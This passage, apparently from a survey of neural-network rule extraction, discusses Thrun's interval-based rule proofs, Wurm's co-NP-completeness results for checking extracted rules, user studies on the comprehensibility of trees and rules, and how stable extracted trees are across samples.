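4. Repeat both steps. If the remaining conditions contradict each other, no input within the rule's ranges can produce the wrong class, so the rule is true.

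As in *NeuroLinear*, an interval of activations corresponds to an interval of weighted sums. All the conditions between two layers are then linear, so the new limits can be computed with linear programming, a standard way to maximize or minimize a weighted sum under linear constraints.

An invented network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two sigmoid units, h₁ = s(8x − 4) and h₂ = s(4 − 8x). It predicts class 1 if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 0.9. The two activations always add up to 1, so the network always predicts class 1, but the method has to detect this.

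It starts by assuming that h₁ + h₂ is at most 0.9. Both activations lie between 0.018 and 0.982. Since h₂ is at least 0.018, h₁ is at most 0.882, so x is at most 0.751. By the same argument for h₂, x is at least 0.249. Within this narrower range, both activations are at least 0.118, so neither can exceed 0.782. Each round raises the lower limit by 0.1, and in the fifth round no value of x remains.

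Thrun tested the method on a network that used five hidden units to predict a robot arm's position from its joint angles. The rules had to separate safe joint positions from those that would drive the arm into the table. Thrun started from a random position and widened the ranges as long as the method could still prove the rule.

One rule classified the arm as safe whenever the second joint was at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, and it covered 17.1% of all positions. Most rules covered far less. The first 10 covered 30.2% of positions, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. (Thrun writes that 11 rules covered over half of the positions, but the published table gives 47.8% for the first 100.) The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so rules close to it can cover only small areas.

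Thrun suggested that a decision tree could supply the rules to check. Each path in an extracted tree is a rule that Thrun's method can check, so one could try to prove the tree leaf by leaf. However, the method can fail to prove a true rule because it records a separate interval for each unit but not which activations occur together. It also needs many runs of linear programming.

D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) also aimed for a guarantee. *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* describes their extraction method as "sound", which in logic means it derives only true statements, and reports very high fidelity.

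### How hard it is to check a rule

How difficult such checks are in general is the subject of a September 2025 paper by Wurm, *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025). Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun's proofs are about thirty years older, and Prophecy also proves some of its rules with a solver. The paper's contribution is to define three problems precisely and determine their complexity:

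- Does a given rule hold for a given network on every possible input?
- Is a set of rules *consistent*, meaning that some network could obey all of them?
- Is a set of rules *exhaustive*, meaning that it allows at most one output for each input?

The first question matters most for an extracted tree. Wurm proves that answering it is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, whether the rule uses axis-parallel, oblique or M-of-N conditions. It is also co-NP-complete for monotonicity rules, such as "raising this input never lowers the output", and for networks whose inputs and units are all binary.

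Checking whether a rule holds for a network is co-NP-complete. A false rule can always be refuted briefly by giving the activation pattern of one counterexample. Fixing the pattern makes the network linear, so linear programming can quickly check whether an input with that pattern violates the rule. But no known algorithm confirms every true rule in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

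The proof converts a logical formula into a ReLU network with one input per variable. The network's output can reach 1 if and only if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is therefore true exactly when the formula has no solution, and deciding whether a formula has a solution is a standard hard problem. The rule is as simple as possible, so the difficulty comes from the network. A smaller tree has fewer rules to check, but each check can still be hard.

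Trying every activation pattern in a network with 50 ReLU units could require solving 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) linear programs, which would take 36 years at a million per second. Solvers such as Marabou avoid most of this work, and the theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular large network may be easy to check. Still, a method that always finishes quickly will fail to prove some true rules, unless these problems are easier than commonly believed.

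Consistency and exhaustiveness are also hard to decide for axis-parallel, oblique and M-of-N rules. Both are easy to decide for monotonicity rules. Any constant function obeys all of these rules, so a set of them is always consistent and never exhaustive.

One of Wurm's theorems seems to make rule extraction impossible. If a finite set of axis-parallel, oblique and M-of-N rules is both consistent and exhaustive, any ReLU network that satisfies the rules must compute a constant. This is because wherever the network's output slopes, one can change that output slightly within a small region without breaking any rule.

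However, the theorem concerns the network's numerical output, so a tree that predicts only the class can still match the network perfectly. The theorem also does not apply to the exact trees in the previous section, because their leaves express the output as a linear function of the inputs, which Wurm's rules cannot do.

### What experiments with readers found

Few extraction papers include a study of whether people can read the results. Bastani and colleagues ran one, but they told participants to ignore any prior knowledge of the subject, so it measured only how well people could read the model's structure.

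*RuleMatrix* (2018) tested rules extracted from a neural network that predicted diabetes and had two hidden layers of 20 units. Participants used an interactive display of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions. They completed 12 tasks, averaging about 74 seconds per task, and mostly answered correctly. They took longer when they had to compare several rules and features. One participant had trouble understanding that a rule applies only when all its conditions are true.

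The most detailed evidence on size comes from trees that had nothing to do with networks. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that classify animals. The participants were data-mining experts, other computer specialists and students, and 52 of them completed all 98 questions. The four main tasks gave these results:

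| Task | Average time per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Say which features would have to change for another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check a statement against the tree | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Find an unusual property within a class | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

Over 90% of participants found a tree with 4 leaves easier to understand than one with 10, and average difficulty ratings rose with the number of leaves (correlation 0.97). But the depth of the leaf needed to answer a question affected time and perceived difficulty more than the number of leaves did, so a large tree can still be convenient if the most common cases end near the root. An exact tree with one test per hidden unit on every path does not have this advantage.

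Participants also found trees easier to understand when the names were meaningful. On a scale where 3 means "much more comprehensible", their average rating was 1.54 for meaningful names over random ones, compared with 1.92 for the 4-leaf tree over the 10-leaf tree. A small tree therefore loses much of its readability if it tests unnamed hidden units. Negation also hindered readers, more than additional depth or leaves did.

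Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger trees, because participants did not, on average, rate any of the 11 trees as difficult. Experts found the unusual property 89% of the time, compared with 64% for students, so a study of data scientists may overestimate how well physicians would do.

Whether a tree is the best format is less clear. Huysmans and colleagues compared decision trees, rules and decision tables in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats. They classified cases, checked statements and decided whether two models were equivalent. They did best with tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. The survey in *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) adds that people tended to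 take longer on more complex tasks.

Rules may also be harder to use when their order matters. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 undergraduates used several kinds of rule-based models to make predictions. They were least accurate with an ordered list joined by "else if", possibly because each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do.

People do not necessarily find shorter rules more convincing. In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) distinguish whether people can apply a model without mistakes (comprehensibility) from whether they are willing to accept it as an explanation (plausibility). They collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 participants on rules from four domains. Participants had no general preference for shorter rules, and in two domains they preferred longer ones.

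Asking experts to approve an extracted tree calls for caution. A physician can judge whether the tree's rules agree with medical knowledge, but not whether the network uses them, and may reject an implausible rule that accurately describes a bad network.

### Whether the same tree comes out twice

A reader may also want to know whether repeating the extraction would give the same tree. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list consistency as a measure of rule quality, but unlike Wurm, they use the word to mean that rules extracted after separate training sessions of the network give similar predictions. Two trees can be consistent in this sense and still test different features, as the salary example shows.

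The same network can yield different trees depending on the sample used to extract them. Suppose feature A matches the network's answer in 90% of cases and feature B in 88%, with independent errors, and the algorithm splits first on whichever matches more often in its sample. With 100 cases, B matches more often in over a quarter of samples, and choosing it may change everything below the root. With 10,000 cases, this almost never happens. Query-based methods can therefore reduce the problem by using the network to label more inputs.

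In the ECLAIRE experiments, DeepRED's rule counts for XOR had a standard deviation larger than their average. That figure does not show how much of the variation came from the data and how much came from differences between the trained networks.

An exact conversion of the whole network has no sampling error, but different trees can still describe the same function. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves every output unchanged but reverses the order of their tests in the tree. Retraining can easily change the order of the units because that order is arbitrary.

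A difference between extracted trees can be useful to a developer, as when a test on chlorides set apart the poorly performing wine networks. To check that such a difference comes from the networks rather than the sampling, one can first extract several trees from a single network, using new samples each time. If those trees already disagree about chlorides, the test is weak evidence of why one network is worse than another.
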